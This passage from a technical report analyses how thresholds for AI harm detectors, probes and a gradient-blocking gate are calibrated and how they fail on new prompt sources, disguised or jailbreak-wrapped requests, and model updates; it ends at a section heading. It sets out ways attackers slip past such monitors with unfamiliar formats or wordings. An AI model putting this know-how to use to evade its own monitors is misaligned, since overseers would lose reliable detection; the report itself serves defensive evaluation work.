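where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* samples out of *n*. The sum is the probability that at least *k* of the calibration samples come from the lowest-scoring 1 − α of the source, which is what has to happen for the threshold to end up too low. If even *k* = *n* fails the test, the calibration set is too small. With α and δ both at 5%, the minimum is 59 samples.

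The next table compares four choices for 200 calibration samples.

| What the provider wants | Position of the threshold | Expected block rate | Chance that the true rate is below 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 95% of the calibration samples | 190 | 94.5% | 58% |
| Block 95% of new samples on average | 191 | 95.0% | 45% |
| Block at least 95% with 95% confidence | 196 | 97.5% | 3% |
| Block every calibration sample | 200 | 99.5% | less than 0.01% |

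Tong and colleagues found the same weakness when they simulated the simplest rule. They chose a threshold for each of 1,000 simulated data sets that kept the error on the samples at or below 5%, but only about half of the thresholds kept the true error below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several splits of the data, did no better.

The calculation also applies to a threshold set on harmless samples. If the threshold is the tenth-highest of 1,000 harmless scores, which is roughly how Shire and Kim set theirs, the true false-positive rate has a 90% chance of lying between about 0.5% and 1.6%. Tighter control takes a lot of data. Marques calculates that 1,806 calibration samples are needed to keep the true rate within one percentage point of a 95% target with 95% probability.

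All these rates are averages over the source, so they can hide large differences between kinds of harm. Vovk gives the example of a predictor with a 5% error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and for no women. A gate that blocks 99% of a source could miss every example in a category that makes up 1% of it. Calibrating each category separately fixes this, but each category then needs its own samples. Claiming a 99% block rate with 95% confidence in each of ten categories would take 2,990 samples in total. Vovk also proves that an exact guarantee for each individual input is generally impossible in any useful form.

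### Why build samples don't count

The *n* in these formulas counts only samples that were not used to build the detector. The counting argument works only if the old and new samples are interchangeable, but a detector responds differently to samples it was fitted to than to others. Tong and colleagues therefore require a left-out sample, and Marques likewise keeps the calibration data out of the model's training.

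The gate is an extreme case, because the provider chooses its matrix *W* to give the build samples low scores. In the earlier three-dimensional example, a threshold set on the two build states alone would have been 0, which would have blocked both but let the harmful calibration state through.

In Huang and colleagues' JailbreakBench and HarmBench settings, *n*, the number of calibration samples not used to build *W*, is zero, so the 100% block rate can't be used to predict whether the next example will be blocked. For BeaverTails, *n* is 100. If those 100 samples were drawn at random from BeaverTails, new samples from the same collection should escape about 1% of the time or less, and with 95% confidence no more than 3% would. This bound still holds when the build samples are included in taking the maximum, because including them can only raise the threshold. The attack in Huang and colleagues'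 main experiments used no new examples, so it doesn't test this prediction.

Calibration samples can also lose their value if the provider uses their scores to decide how many directions *W* should keep or which layer to read, because the detector is then partly fitted to them. The cleanest procedure is to settle every design choice first, then score the calibration set once.

The provider therefore has to divide a limited supply of harmful examples between the two uses. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) analyses this trade-off for numerical predictions, where the split affects the width of the prediction intervals. Tong and colleagues use half for each by default, which leaves few examples for either use when the important class is rare. In their data on state-led mass killings, only 60 of 6,365 observations record the start of one. Half of these gives an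 *n* of 30, and by their formula no threshold can then guarantee a miss rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence. Full conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe, avoids the split by refitting the detector with each new sample included, but that isn't possible with a gate that the provider has already frozen and released.

Near-duplicates also reduce the effective size of a calibration set. Suppose a set of 100 consists of 20 requests, each in five wordings that score almost the same. The highest score is then in practice the highest of 20, so a new request escapes with a probability of about 1 in 21 instead of 1 in 101. The 95% lower bound on the share of requests blocked falls from 97.0% to 86.1%. Tong and colleagues list the need for independent samples as a limitation of their method. A calibration sample that closely resembles a build sample is even worse,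 because it shares the build sample's bias towards a low score.

### Harmful samples outside the build set

Huang and colleagues use the term blocking generalisation for the question of whether a gate built from some harmful samples also gives low scores to others from the same distribution. They examined this on Qwen3-14B by plotting the scores of harmful samples used to build *W*, harmful samples left out of it, and safe samples, all from the BeaverTails setting. The left-out harmful samples tended to score lower than the safe ones. The score therefore reflects something that harmful samples share, beyond the particular ones the provider used.

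Huang and colleagues describe this as a tendency and don't report a block rate for the left-out samples at a threshold fixed without them. Two groups can differ clearly on average and still overlap at the edge, where a strict threshold lies. The safe and harmful samples do overlap here, since only 79% of safe samples passed under the strict policy. Huang and colleagues also report that, as the harmful set grows, more left-out harmful samples come close to the region of the safe samples.

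### How many examples fit into the null space

Huang and colleagues measured how many harmful examples the exact null space can accommodate. They added examples one at a time until no empty direction remained.

| Model | Harmful data | Most examples with an exact null space | Tokens in those examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | JailbreakBench | 91 | 11,744 |
| Qwen3-14B | BeaverTails | 45 | 8,067 |
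| Qwen3-14B | HarmBench | 14 | 5,503 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | JailbreakBench | 73 | 9,239 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTails | 35 | 6,256 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 13 | 4,671 |

The limits are low because every token in an example contributes a hidden state. These states have 5,120 dimensions in Qwen3-14B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, so if each one added a new direction, the null space would disappear after that many tokens. On HarmBench it lasts only slightly longer. Huang and colleagues attribute the differences between collections to how varied the data are, but the length of the examples also matters a great deal. On Qwen3-14B, JailbreakBench allows 6.5 times as many examples as HarmBench but only about twice as many tokens, because the HarmBench examples are about three times as long.

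The approximate version has no such hard limit. Huang and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-14B with BeaverTails. They set the threshold to block 95% of the harmful build samples, then measured how many held-out safe samples passed. All the safe samples passed with about 200 build samples, but just over 60% did with 500.

These figures probably make the trade-off look better than it is. The 95% target applies to build samples, whose scores are biased downwards, so blocking 95% of new harmful samples would probably require a higher threshold, which would block more safe ones.

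### More data against a smaller margin

A provider who wants a stronger claim needs more harmful examples, but every way of using them with this gate has a drawback. Adding them to the build set fills more of the space, and the remaining directions separate harmful from safe states less well. Huang and colleagues call this a fundamental limit on scale. With enough harmful data, the scores of harmful and safe states overlap so much that no fixed threshold can separate them reliably.

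Adding new samples to the calibration set doesn't change *W*, but it can raise the threshold. Under the strict policy the threshold is a maximum, so new samples can never lower it. Going from 100 calibration samples to 200 has a 50% chance of raising it, and going from 100 to 2,995 has a 97% chance. Each increase in the threshold can only reduce the safe pass rate.

This second drawback comes mostly from requiring a 100% block rate. If the provider instead wants to block at least 95% with 95% confidence, more calibration data help on both counts. With 59 samples, the threshold has to be the highest score, and the expected block rate is 98.3%. With 200 samples the expected rate is 97.5%, and with 1,000 it is 96.1%. More samples allow a lower threshold, which brings the expected block rate closer to the provider's 95% target, and fewer safe samples lose their gradient. A provider could build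 the gate from 100 examples and calibrate it on 1,000 others, a split that Huang and colleagues didn't try. But at a true block rate of 95%, about five of an attacker's 100 fresh examples would still get through.

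## Does the threshold hold on harmful prompts from other sources?

The escape rates calculated so far assume that the next harmful prompt comes from the same source as the calibration set. Developers can't ensure this, and someone trying to get past a detector will write prompts unlike the developer's examples.

### Why more samples from the old source don't help

If a developer shuffles 100 English calibration prompts with one new prompt in Welsh, anyone can pick out the new one. The 101 prompts are therefore not exchangeable, and there is no reason to think that each is equally likely to have the highest score. The Welsh prompt may score like the others, but the developer can't determine that from the English prompts.

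To see what a larger calibration set would do, take the gate's strict policy again, where low scores mean harmful and the threshold is the highest of *n* calibration scores. Let *F*(*s*) be the share of the old source that scores at or below *s*. A new prompt with score *s* escapes if all *n* calibration samples score below it, which (ignoring ties) has probability *F*(*s*)ⁿ. The overall escape rate is the average of this over the new source:

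escape rate = E[*F*(*S*)ⁿ],

where *S* is the score of a random harmful prompt from the new source. If the new source is the same as the old one, this works out at 1/(*n* + 1), as before. But suppose 30% of the new prompts score higher than anything the old source can produce. For those prompts *F*(*s*) is 1, and 1 to any power is still 1. If the other 70% score like the old source, 30.7% of new prompts escape with 100 calibration samples and 30.02% escape with 2,995. The developer has collected thirty times as many samples and gained less than one percentage point.

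Lower targets have the same problem. If a threshold is meant to block 95% of harmful prompts from the old source, more samples from that source bring its block rate closer to 95%, but the rate on the new source could still be anything from 0 to 100%. A developer could bound the difference between the two rates by measuring how much the sources' scores differ, but that requires samples from the new source, which the developer could use to calibrate the threshold instead. Shire and Kim point out that a recent method for bounding a monitor's false alarms also relies on calibration data that are exchangeable with the data the monitor receives in deployment. Without exchangeable data, a developer can only find out how well a threshold works on a new source by testing it there.

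### A threshold carried from one benchmark to another

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. For example, a question about killing a Python process has a counterpart about killing a person. The paper is mostly about reusing a probe on a changed model, but Tsatsos also ran each probe on its original model with prompts from outside XSTest.

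Most of these prompts came from OR-Bench, a benchmark that measures needless refusals. It supplied 655 prompts that its moderation process labeled toxic and 1,319 that sound harmful but that it labeled safe. Tsatsos added 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, such as a request for tips on staying healthy. The probes are logistic regressions on a single layer's activations, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt, and a higher score indicates a more harmful prompt.

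Tsatsos tried two cut-offs. The first is the probe's default score of zero, at which it estimates a 50% probability that the prompt is unsafe. The second is the score at which the probe catches 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. The table gives the share of the new prompts that the probe flags at each cut-off.

| Model | Toxic, at zero | Harmful-sounding but safe, at zero | Ordinary, at zero | Toxic, at the 90% XSTest cut-off |
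|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 67% | 29% | 3% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 35% | 1% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 42% | 3% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81% | 29% | 0% | 34% |

The last column is the most direct test of a carried-over threshold. A developer who expected to catch nine harmful prompts in ten would catch only two or three. Tsatsos attributes this to OR-Bench's toxic prompts getting lower scores than XSTest's unsafe ones, and recommends recalibrating on each new dataset.

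The fall from 90% probably overstates the effect of changing the source, because Tsatsos seems to have measured the 90% on the prompts used to train the probe. The 90% cut-off flags fewer toxic prompts than a cut-off of zero does, so it must be above zero, which means that at least 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts scored above zero. That would be surprisingly good for prompts the probe had never seen, given its AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 on unseen XSTest prompts. It would be expected on training prompts, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit 450 examples almost perfectly. The paper doesn't specify which scores it used. If they were training scores, some of the drop would have appeared on new XSTest prompts too, because probes usually perform better on their training data.

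The figures at a cut-off of zero don't have this problem, because Tsatsos didn't choose that cut-off to reach any target. At zero, the probes flag 29% to 42% of the safe prompts that sound harmful. These false alarms would matter a great deal to a nurse asking about overdoses or a teacher preparing a lesson on extremism, but hardly at all to most users, whose requests look more like Alpaca's, where the probes flag at most 3%.

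This is partly because the probes respond to how a prompt is worded. Tsatsos compared them with a simple classifier that uses only short sequences of characters. On XSTest, where both safe and unsafe prompts contain alarming words, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the classifier's. On OR-Bench the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and for Llama-3.1-8B the two confidence intervals overlapped. If a detector has partly learned the vocabulary and style of one benchmark, prompts written by other people for another benchmark will score differently. OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation, so some of the "safe" prompts that the probes flag may be less safe than their label.

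### Disguised requests and reworded harmless ones

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) used 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 2,248 prompts reworded without changing the underlying request. The 1,712 harmful prompts had unusual spelling or phrasing, a persuasive justification, or a jailbreak wrapper (text meant to talk the model out of refusing). Of the 536 harmless prompts, 300 had the same kind of wrapper, and 236 were everyday instructions with one or two words changed to sound violent or criminal, such as a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination".

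On plain prompts, all the activation-based monitors separated harmful from harmless almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.998. Mishra and colleagues then set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged as many plain harmless prompts as the model itself refused, which was 1% for the median model. They applied the same threshold to the reworded prompts.

A linear probe trained on 2,000 examples of each class flagged 72% of the persuasively framed harmful prompts that the model had answered and 79% of the jailbreak-wrapped ones. The probe therefore seems to recognise harm that got past the model, but at the same threshold it also flagged 35% of the reworded harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier from Meta that reads the text, flagged 37% of these, while the models themselves refused only 4.5%.

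When the wording changed, a threshold chosen for a false-positive rate of about 1% produced a rate of about 35%. The probe still flagged harmful prompts roughly twice as often as harmless ones, but much of its apparent success came from flagging unusual prompts, whether or not they were harmful.

### Comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate

Comparing the probe's 72% or 79% with the 32% of harmful prompts that the models caught by refusing is unfair, because the probe raised about eight times as many false alarms. Any detector can catch more harmful prompts by flagging more prompts. A useless detector that flagged 35% of all prompts at random would catch 35% of the harmful ones, slightly more than the models caught by refusing.

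Comparing a monitor with a model's refusals is fair only if both raise the same number of false alarms. A model's refusals give one false-alarm rate and one detection rate, but a monitor's rates depend on its threshold, so the threshold has to be adjusted to match the refusals. For each model, Mishra and colleagues counted how many of the 536 reworded harmless prompts it refused, set the monitor's threshold to flag the same number, and compared the share of harmful prompts each method caught. The shares for the median model were as follows.

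| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, at the end of the request | 22.5% |
| Word-count classifier | 23.9% |
| Linear probe, at the end of the request | 31.5% |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 43.9% |

Latent Guard is a published monitor that compares a prompt's activations with those of an average harmful and an average harmless prompt. Sentence embeddings are lists of numbers that a separate, much smaller model computes from the text. The linear probe does about as well as the model's own refusals and no better than a classifier that doesn't use the model's activations, although the probe had looked very strong earlier. Each model's threshold is set by about 24 flagged harmless prompts, so differences of a point or two mean little.

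The best result in the table should be interpreted with caution. Just before the reply, a model's activations carry information about whether it will refuse, and Mishra and colleagues show that Latent Guard's score at this position largely follows that decision. It flagged 94% of the harmful prompts that the model refused and 18% of those that it answered. The monitor can improve on refusal only by flagging prompts in the second group, but that group contains fewer real failures than it appears to, because the researchers counted a reply as an answer if it contained none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. In an audit of 135 such answers, only 13 gave harmful help, and most of the others were partial, sanitised or refusals in other words. A monitor of this kind gives a sensitive early reading of whether the model will treat a prompt as harmful, so it is likely to miss prompts disguised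 well enough that the model treats them as entirely harmless.

Some disguised prompts are an exception to the general pattern. The models refused only 4.7% of persuasively framed harmful prompts, while most activation-based monitors caught more than that at the matched rate, up to 26% when reading at the end of the request. The models refused 65% of harmful prompts with unusual spelling and phrasing, and most monitors reading at the end of the request caught a smaller share.

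### The choice of harmless prompts

Even at a matched false-alarm rate, the choice of which harmless prompts to count can reverse the result. The linear probe at the end of the request caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the model's refusals did when Mishra and colleagues set the threshold only on harmless prompts with alarming words, but 8 points fewer when they set it only on harmless prompts wrapped in jailbreaks.

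The probe's training set included many harmless requests that sound alarming, so the probe gave such requests low scores, and a low threshold was enough to keep false alarms rare. But at that threshold it flagged 59% of the harmless prompts with jailbreak wrappers, compared with 4% for the models. A developer who calibrated on alarming-sounding requests and then received prompts with jailbreak wrappers would unintentionally have a very strict filter. Mishra and colleagues sensibly recommend calibrating on difficult harmless prompts, but their result suggests that the developer needs several kinds.

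Latent Guard's published threshold can fail in opposite directions on different models, so the kind of error is hard to predict. It flags a prompt when the score is at least zero, whatever the model. On the jailbreak-wrapped prompts, the version for Qwen3-32B missed 80% of the harmful prompts and flagged 3% of the harmless ones. The version for Gemma-3-12B missed 11% of the harmful prompts and flagged 79% of the harmless ones.

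Moving the threshold wouldn't fix either of them. When a detector flags at random, the share of harmful prompts it misses and the share of harmless ones it flags add up to 100%. For Latent Guard, the sum was between 78% and 96% in the 15 models. Its AUROC on the whole reworded set was 0.62 in the median model, so harmful and harmless scores overlap heavily, and any threshold would either miss many harmful prompts or flag many harmless ones.

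### Ranking often carries over better than the cut-off

Other detectors lose much less of their ranking ability on new sources. Tsatsos's probes, trained only on XSTest, ranked OR-Bench's toxic prompts above Alpaca's ordinary instructions with an AUROC between 0.944 and 0.998. Rewording harmful requests lowered Llama Guard 3's AUROC against plain harmless ones by at most 0.03. More training data also helps. When Mishra and colleagues trained their linear probe on 2,000 examples of each class, persuasive framing no longer reduced its ranking ability, and its AUROC on those prompts was 0.11 higher than the embedding classifier's.

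These good figures all compare harmful prompts with plain or ordinary harmless ones. The detectors rank prompts less accurately when the harmless ones are also difficult, which is where a detector's judgement matters most. The AUROC of Tsatsos's probes falls to between 0.67 and 0.84 against OR-Bench's harmful-sounding safe prompts, and Llama Guard 3's is 0.81 on the full reworded set.

A fixed threshold may fail on new prompts even when the classifier still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 has a built-in threshold: it labels a prompt unsafe when it assigns "unsafe" a higher probability than "safe". This threshold was too high for persuasively framed requests, as the classifier flagged only 11% of those whose plain version it had flagged. A threshold set on plain harmless prompts was too low, and the classifier then flagged 37% of the reworded harmless prompts.

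A likely explanation is that a wide gap separates Llama Guard 3's scores for harmless and harmful plain prompts. Its AUROC on these prompts was perfect, meaning that every harmful prompt scored above every harmless one. Any threshold in the gap classifies the plain prompts perfectly, so the developer has no evidence for choosing one over another. The reworded prompts, both harmful and harmless, seem to score in or near the gap, where their classification depends on the threshold's exact position. A threshold can therefore be largely arbitrary even when AUROC on the calibration source is near-perfect.

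Shire and Kim cite three other 2026 studies of fixed thresholds. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo and colleagues froze a threshold on internal harmfulness scores and changed the inputs. They found that F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct, can fall more than AUROC does. This matches the pattern in Llama Guard 3.

Biswas's *Confidently Wrong* studied detectors for prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in material that a model reads, such as a web page. The thresholds allowed 1% of clean harmless prompts to be flagged, and Biswas measured the actual rates as the attacks changed. Even before any change, the detectors' scores were a poor guide to the probability of an attack, and an average over all prompts could conceal this. Prompt injection differs somewhat from harmful requests, so the study is only indirect evidence.

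Gao's *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* locked thresholds for activation monitors on one part of the data and measured detections and false alarms on another, without changing the model. Mishra and colleagues cite it for the finding that AUROC doesn't rank alarm policies correctly. A developer choosing between two monitors would therefore need to compare them at the thresholds the developer will use.

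### The gate and unfamiliar formats

The gate for released weights is probably more sensitive to changes in the prompts than a probe is. Huang and colleagues write in their discussion of limitations that even minor perturbations of the input can make the null space ineffective. They also describe hard gradient blocking as highly susceptible to changes in the format and form of the data.

This happens because the thresholds are very small. On Qwen3-14B with JailbreakBench, the gate blocks an example only if its score is at most 0.00049. A harmful example that would otherwise score 0 can therefore pass if a different layout or language gives its vector a component of just 0.05% of the vector's length in the directions that the build set leaves empty.

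The probes above sometimes scored prompts from a new source too high and sometimes too low, so they produced both false alarms and missed attacks. The gate instead treats anything far from the provider's harmful examples as safe, so it tends to pass unfamiliar examples, both harmless and harmful.

Huang and colleagues claim only that the gate extends to new harmful samples from the same distribution. An attacker has no reason to stay within that distribution and could easily produce about 100 examples in a different format.

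The reference set could include more formats, languages and kinds of harm, but with this gate, fewer safe examples tend to pass when there is more harmful data. Huang and colleagues suggest future research on softer blocking. A gate that reduced the gradient gradually as the score fell would not treat examples scoring 0.00049 and 0.00050 in opposite ways, but an example scoring far above that range would still train the model at nearly full strength.

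## Does the threshold survive ordinary fine-tuning and model updates?

A model's weights change even without an attacker. Developers turn base models, which only continue text, into chat models, fine-tune models for particular tasks, and release new versions. These updates also change the scores that a probe gives to the same prompts, so a threshold that used to flag 1% of harmless prompts may then flag 5% or almost none.

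Shire and Kim measured the effect on 16 pairs of public models, each an older model and its successor. They trained a linear probe on the older model and set its threshold to flag at most 1% of harmless calibration prompts. They then applied the same probe and threshold to the newer model, using the same test prompts. The threshold sits near the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores, so it depends on which prompts are in the calibration set. To account for this, they redrew the split between calibration and test prompts 1,000 times and averaged the results. They also ran two of the pairs on a second set of prompts, for a total of 18 test cases.

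They count a threshold as failing if the update at least doubles its false-positive rate or cuts it by at least half. They call doubling "failing closed", because the system blocks more than it should, and halving "failing open". This report uses "over-flagging" and "under-flagging" instead.

### From base models to chat models

The first phase covers seven updates. Six go from a base model to its developer's own chat version of that model, and one goes from a base model to the next base version. The prompts come from two public collections, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix.

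| Update | Prompts | False-positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to chat | Aegis | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to chat | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 71% → 89% | 0.970 → 0.967 |
| Gemma-2-9B to chat | Aegis | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | Aegis | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B to chat | Aegis | 3.1 | 38% → 57% | 0.917 → 0.921 |
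| Llama-3-8B to chat | Aegis | 2.4 | 42% → 54% | 0.916 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3.1-8B to chat | Aegis | 2.2 | 41% → 54% | 0.917 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to chat | WildGuardMix | 2.1 | 70% → 80% | 0.969 → 0.974 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to chat | Aegis | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |

The threshold over-flags in eight of the nine cases. In the worst one, Mistral on Aegis, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, so 100,000 harmless prompts would produce about 15,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. (The multiplier in the table is an average over the 1,000 splits, so it differs slightly from the ratio of these two rates.)

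Scores rose for harmless and harmful prompts alike, so the probe also caught more harmful prompts in all nine cases, without necessarily getting better at recognising them. If the threshold were raised to bring false alarms back to 1%, the Mistral probe would catch about 35% of Aegis's harmful prompts, slightly fewer than before the update.

### Between chat models

The second phase has nine updates, mostly between models that already follow instructions. Four are new releases, and the other five are training steps for OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, whose developers publish intermediate versions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns from example answers, and in direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. All the prompts are from WildGuardMix.

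| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, base to SFT | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 3.1 | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73% → 74% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
| OLMo 2, DPO to final | 1.1 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| OLMo 2, SFT to DPO | 1.1 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
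| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5 | 1.0 | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Tulu 3, DPO to final | 0.9 | 83% → 81% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Tulu 3, SFT to DPO | 0.8 | 83% → 78% | 0.987 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

Here the threshold over-flags in two cases and under-flags in one. The under-flagging case is the second version of Mistral's chat model, where the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5% and false alarms nearly disappeared. A developer who watched only complaints from blocked users would think the filter had improved, even though it was missing nearly two in three harmful prompts.

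AUROC barely reflects these shifts in false alarms and detection. Its largest change across both phases was 0.0058, in the case where false alarms rose fifteenfold. It fell by 0.0043 in the case where detection halved.

### Why the two phases can't be added together

The two phases differ in several ways, so their results should not be pooled into a single count of ten over-flagging thresholds out of 18. In the first phase, Shire and Kim gave every model the bare prompt, even the chat models, and averaged the activations over all of its tokens. In the second, they put the prompt into each chat model's own template, which adds markers and sometimes a system message, and averaged the activations over the user's words only. The calibration sets also differ in size, and Shire and Kim had no written rule for choosing the first phase's updates. Any of these differences, or the kind of update, could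 explain the gap between eight failures in nine and three in nine.

In both over-flagging cases in the second phase, the text that reached the model changed along with the weights, so the weights may not be the only cause. Llama 3.1's template adds a default system message that Llama 3's doesn't have, and the OLMo 2 base model received plain text while its successor received a chat template. Six of the nine updates left the input format unchanged, and of those only the Mistral update produced a failure. That update also changed two settings for handling long inputs, so the weights may not be the only cause there either.

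The four later training steps of OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 are the study's closest match to routine maintenance, and they changed the false-positive rate by at most 22%. *The Base Case*, an anonymous 2026 submission that Shire and Kim cite, found something similar with a threshold set for 5% false alarms. Rankings held up but the threshold drifted, and updates to an already post-trained model moved it less than updates to a base model. The first conversion of a base model into a chat model may well be the riskiest step for a frozen threshold, although Shire and Kim's design can't establish this.

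### How firm the counts are

Shire and Kim chose the limits of double and half after seeing the first phase's scores, and they sorted the 18 cases into failures and non-failures after seeing all 18. They label these counts descriptive. Several cases are close to the limit, and for four of them the range over the 1,000 splits includes the limit of 2.

A separate test on the seven Aegis updates checked whether the threshold missed its 1% target by more after the update than before. It clearly did for only two, Mistral and Gemma 2, because a threshold set on 1,000 prompts is imprecise to begin with. If it happens to flag 0.5% of harmless prompts at release, an update that doubles the rate brings it exactly to the target. For the moderate changes, chance in which prompts were used for calibration matters about as much as the update does.

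With a 5% target, about fifty prompts determine the threshold instead of ten, and the same test finds damage in six of the seven updates. Damage looks less common under the doubling rule, by which only five of all 18 cases over-flag at 5%. A looser target isn't simply safer, because it makes the relative change smaller but also easier to detect.

Whether an update makes a probe over-flag or under-flag can depend on which activations the probe uses. When Shire and Kim used the activations at the last position of the formatted prompt instead of an average over the user's words, no update in the second phase made the probe over-flag, and three made it under-flag. Llama 3.1 doubled the false-positive rate with the average but halved it with the last position. Shire and Kim also chose the probe's layer anew for this comparison, so the change in position may not be the only cause. A developer can't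 assume that an update that makes one probe too strict will do the same to another probe on the same model.

Hardware differences and the choice of a linear probe explain little of the rise in false positives. Running identical weights on two types of graphics card changed the false-positive rate by less than 0.3%. When a small neural network replaced the linear probe, the rate still at least doubled in seven of the nine first-phase cases.

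Average rates can also hide which harmless prompts are affected. After the Phi update, false alarms on WildGuardMix rose by 17%, but the probe flagged XSTest's safe prompts, which use alarming words in harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process, 2.2 times as often as before the update. After the Mistral base-to-chat update, a probe on a middle layer flagged 48% of these safe prompts, up from 5%.

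### Scores that move together

Detection can halve while AUROC barely moves. To see how, suppose that harmless and harmful prompts each have normally distributed scores with standard deviation 1, and that the mean is 0 for harmless prompts and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.326 flags 1% of the harmless prompts. It also catches 75% of the harmful prompts, because it is 0.674 below their mean.

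The difference between the scores of a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one has mean 3 and standard deviation √2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is Φ(3/√2), or 0.983, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

Now suppose an update lowers every score by 1. The mean score for harmful prompts is now 2, below the threshold, and only 37% of harmful prompts still cross it. The mean for harmless prompts is −1, and the false-positive rate falls to 0.04%. But the difference between the means is still 3, so AUROC is still 0.983.

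| Change to every score | False-positive rate | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| lowered by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |
| raised by 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |
| multiplied by 1.3 | 3.7% | 89% | 0.983 |

The second row is very close to the Mistral chat update, where detection fell from 74% to 37% and the false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value. In the last row, the scores are stretched by 30% with no shift, which keeps their order but puts more of the harmless ones past a fixed threshold in the upper tail.

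If scores are roughly normally distributed, small shifts matter more for stricter thresholds, because the tail falls off proportionally faster the further out you go. If every score rises by half a standard deviation, a 5% false-positive rate becomes 12.6%, or 2.5 times as high. A 1% rate becomes 3.4%, and a 0.1% rate becomes 0.48%, nearly five times as high. The low rates that developers of deployed systems aim for are therefore the most easily disturbed.

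### The two-moment model

Shire and Kim tested whether shifts and stretches account for what happened to real scores. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the same quantities after it. Their two-moment model replaces each old score *s* with

*s̃* = μ₁ + (*s* − μ₀)σ₁/σ₀,

and then counts how many of the new values reach the frozen threshold *T*. The formula keeps the order and the overall shape of the old scores and changes only where they are centred and how widely they spread. It doesn't use any harmful prompts.

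Rearranging the formula gives another way to see the effect. On the new model, the frozen threshold acts as if the developer had moved it on the old model to

*T*′ = μ₀ + (*T* − μ₁)σ₀/σ₁.

In the normal example, suppose an update raises the mean score of harmless prompts to 0.4 and the standard deviation to 1.2. The threshold of 2.326 is then (2.326 − 0.4)/1.2, or 1.605, standard deviations above the new mean, and it flags 5.4% of harmless prompts. Accounting only for the change in the mean would give 1.926 and a rate of 2.7%, half the true figure.

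For the second phase, Shire and Kim recorded their predictions before any evaluation scores existed. They looked at 63 combinations, seven layer settings for each of the nine updates. The model's estimate of the change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of them, compared with 46 for a version that uses only the shift.

This is less impressive than it seems, because the rate hardly moved in 41 of the 63 combinations, and a prediction of no change would also have been right for those. Among the 22 where it did move, the two-moment model was close enough in 17 and the shift-only version in nine. In the first phase, where more thresholds moved, the two-moment model was close in 103 of the 120 combinations where the rate moved, and the shift-only version in 32. The change in spread clearly matters, but the model still misses some of the cases that it would be most useful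 to explain.

It also explains changes but doesn't predict them, because a developer has to run harmless prompts through the updated model to find the new mean and standard deviation.

### Why the order survives

An update can change a model's activations substantially and still leave harmful and harmless prompts separable. Tsatsos took probes from four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger R1 model. The direction in activation space from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35° between base model and successor, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

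Trigonometry explains much of this. If the direction separating two groups of prompts rotates by 30°, a probe that still measures along the old direction captures cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation. The distilled models kept between 88% and 98%, more than the angle alone would give. That's enough to rank most pairs of prompts correctly, but the score that divides the groups can still move. Shire and Kim note that after distillation, Tsatsos's transferred probes, used at the default cut-off, flag more of the harmless prompts that sound harmful.

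Refitting the probe gives further evidence that the information remains in the activations. When Shire and Kim trained new probes on the updated models, AUROC typically changed by less than 0.01. The old probe therefore missed very little that a new one could detect, and the failures came almost entirely from the position of the threshold.

### Safety training moves the threshold further

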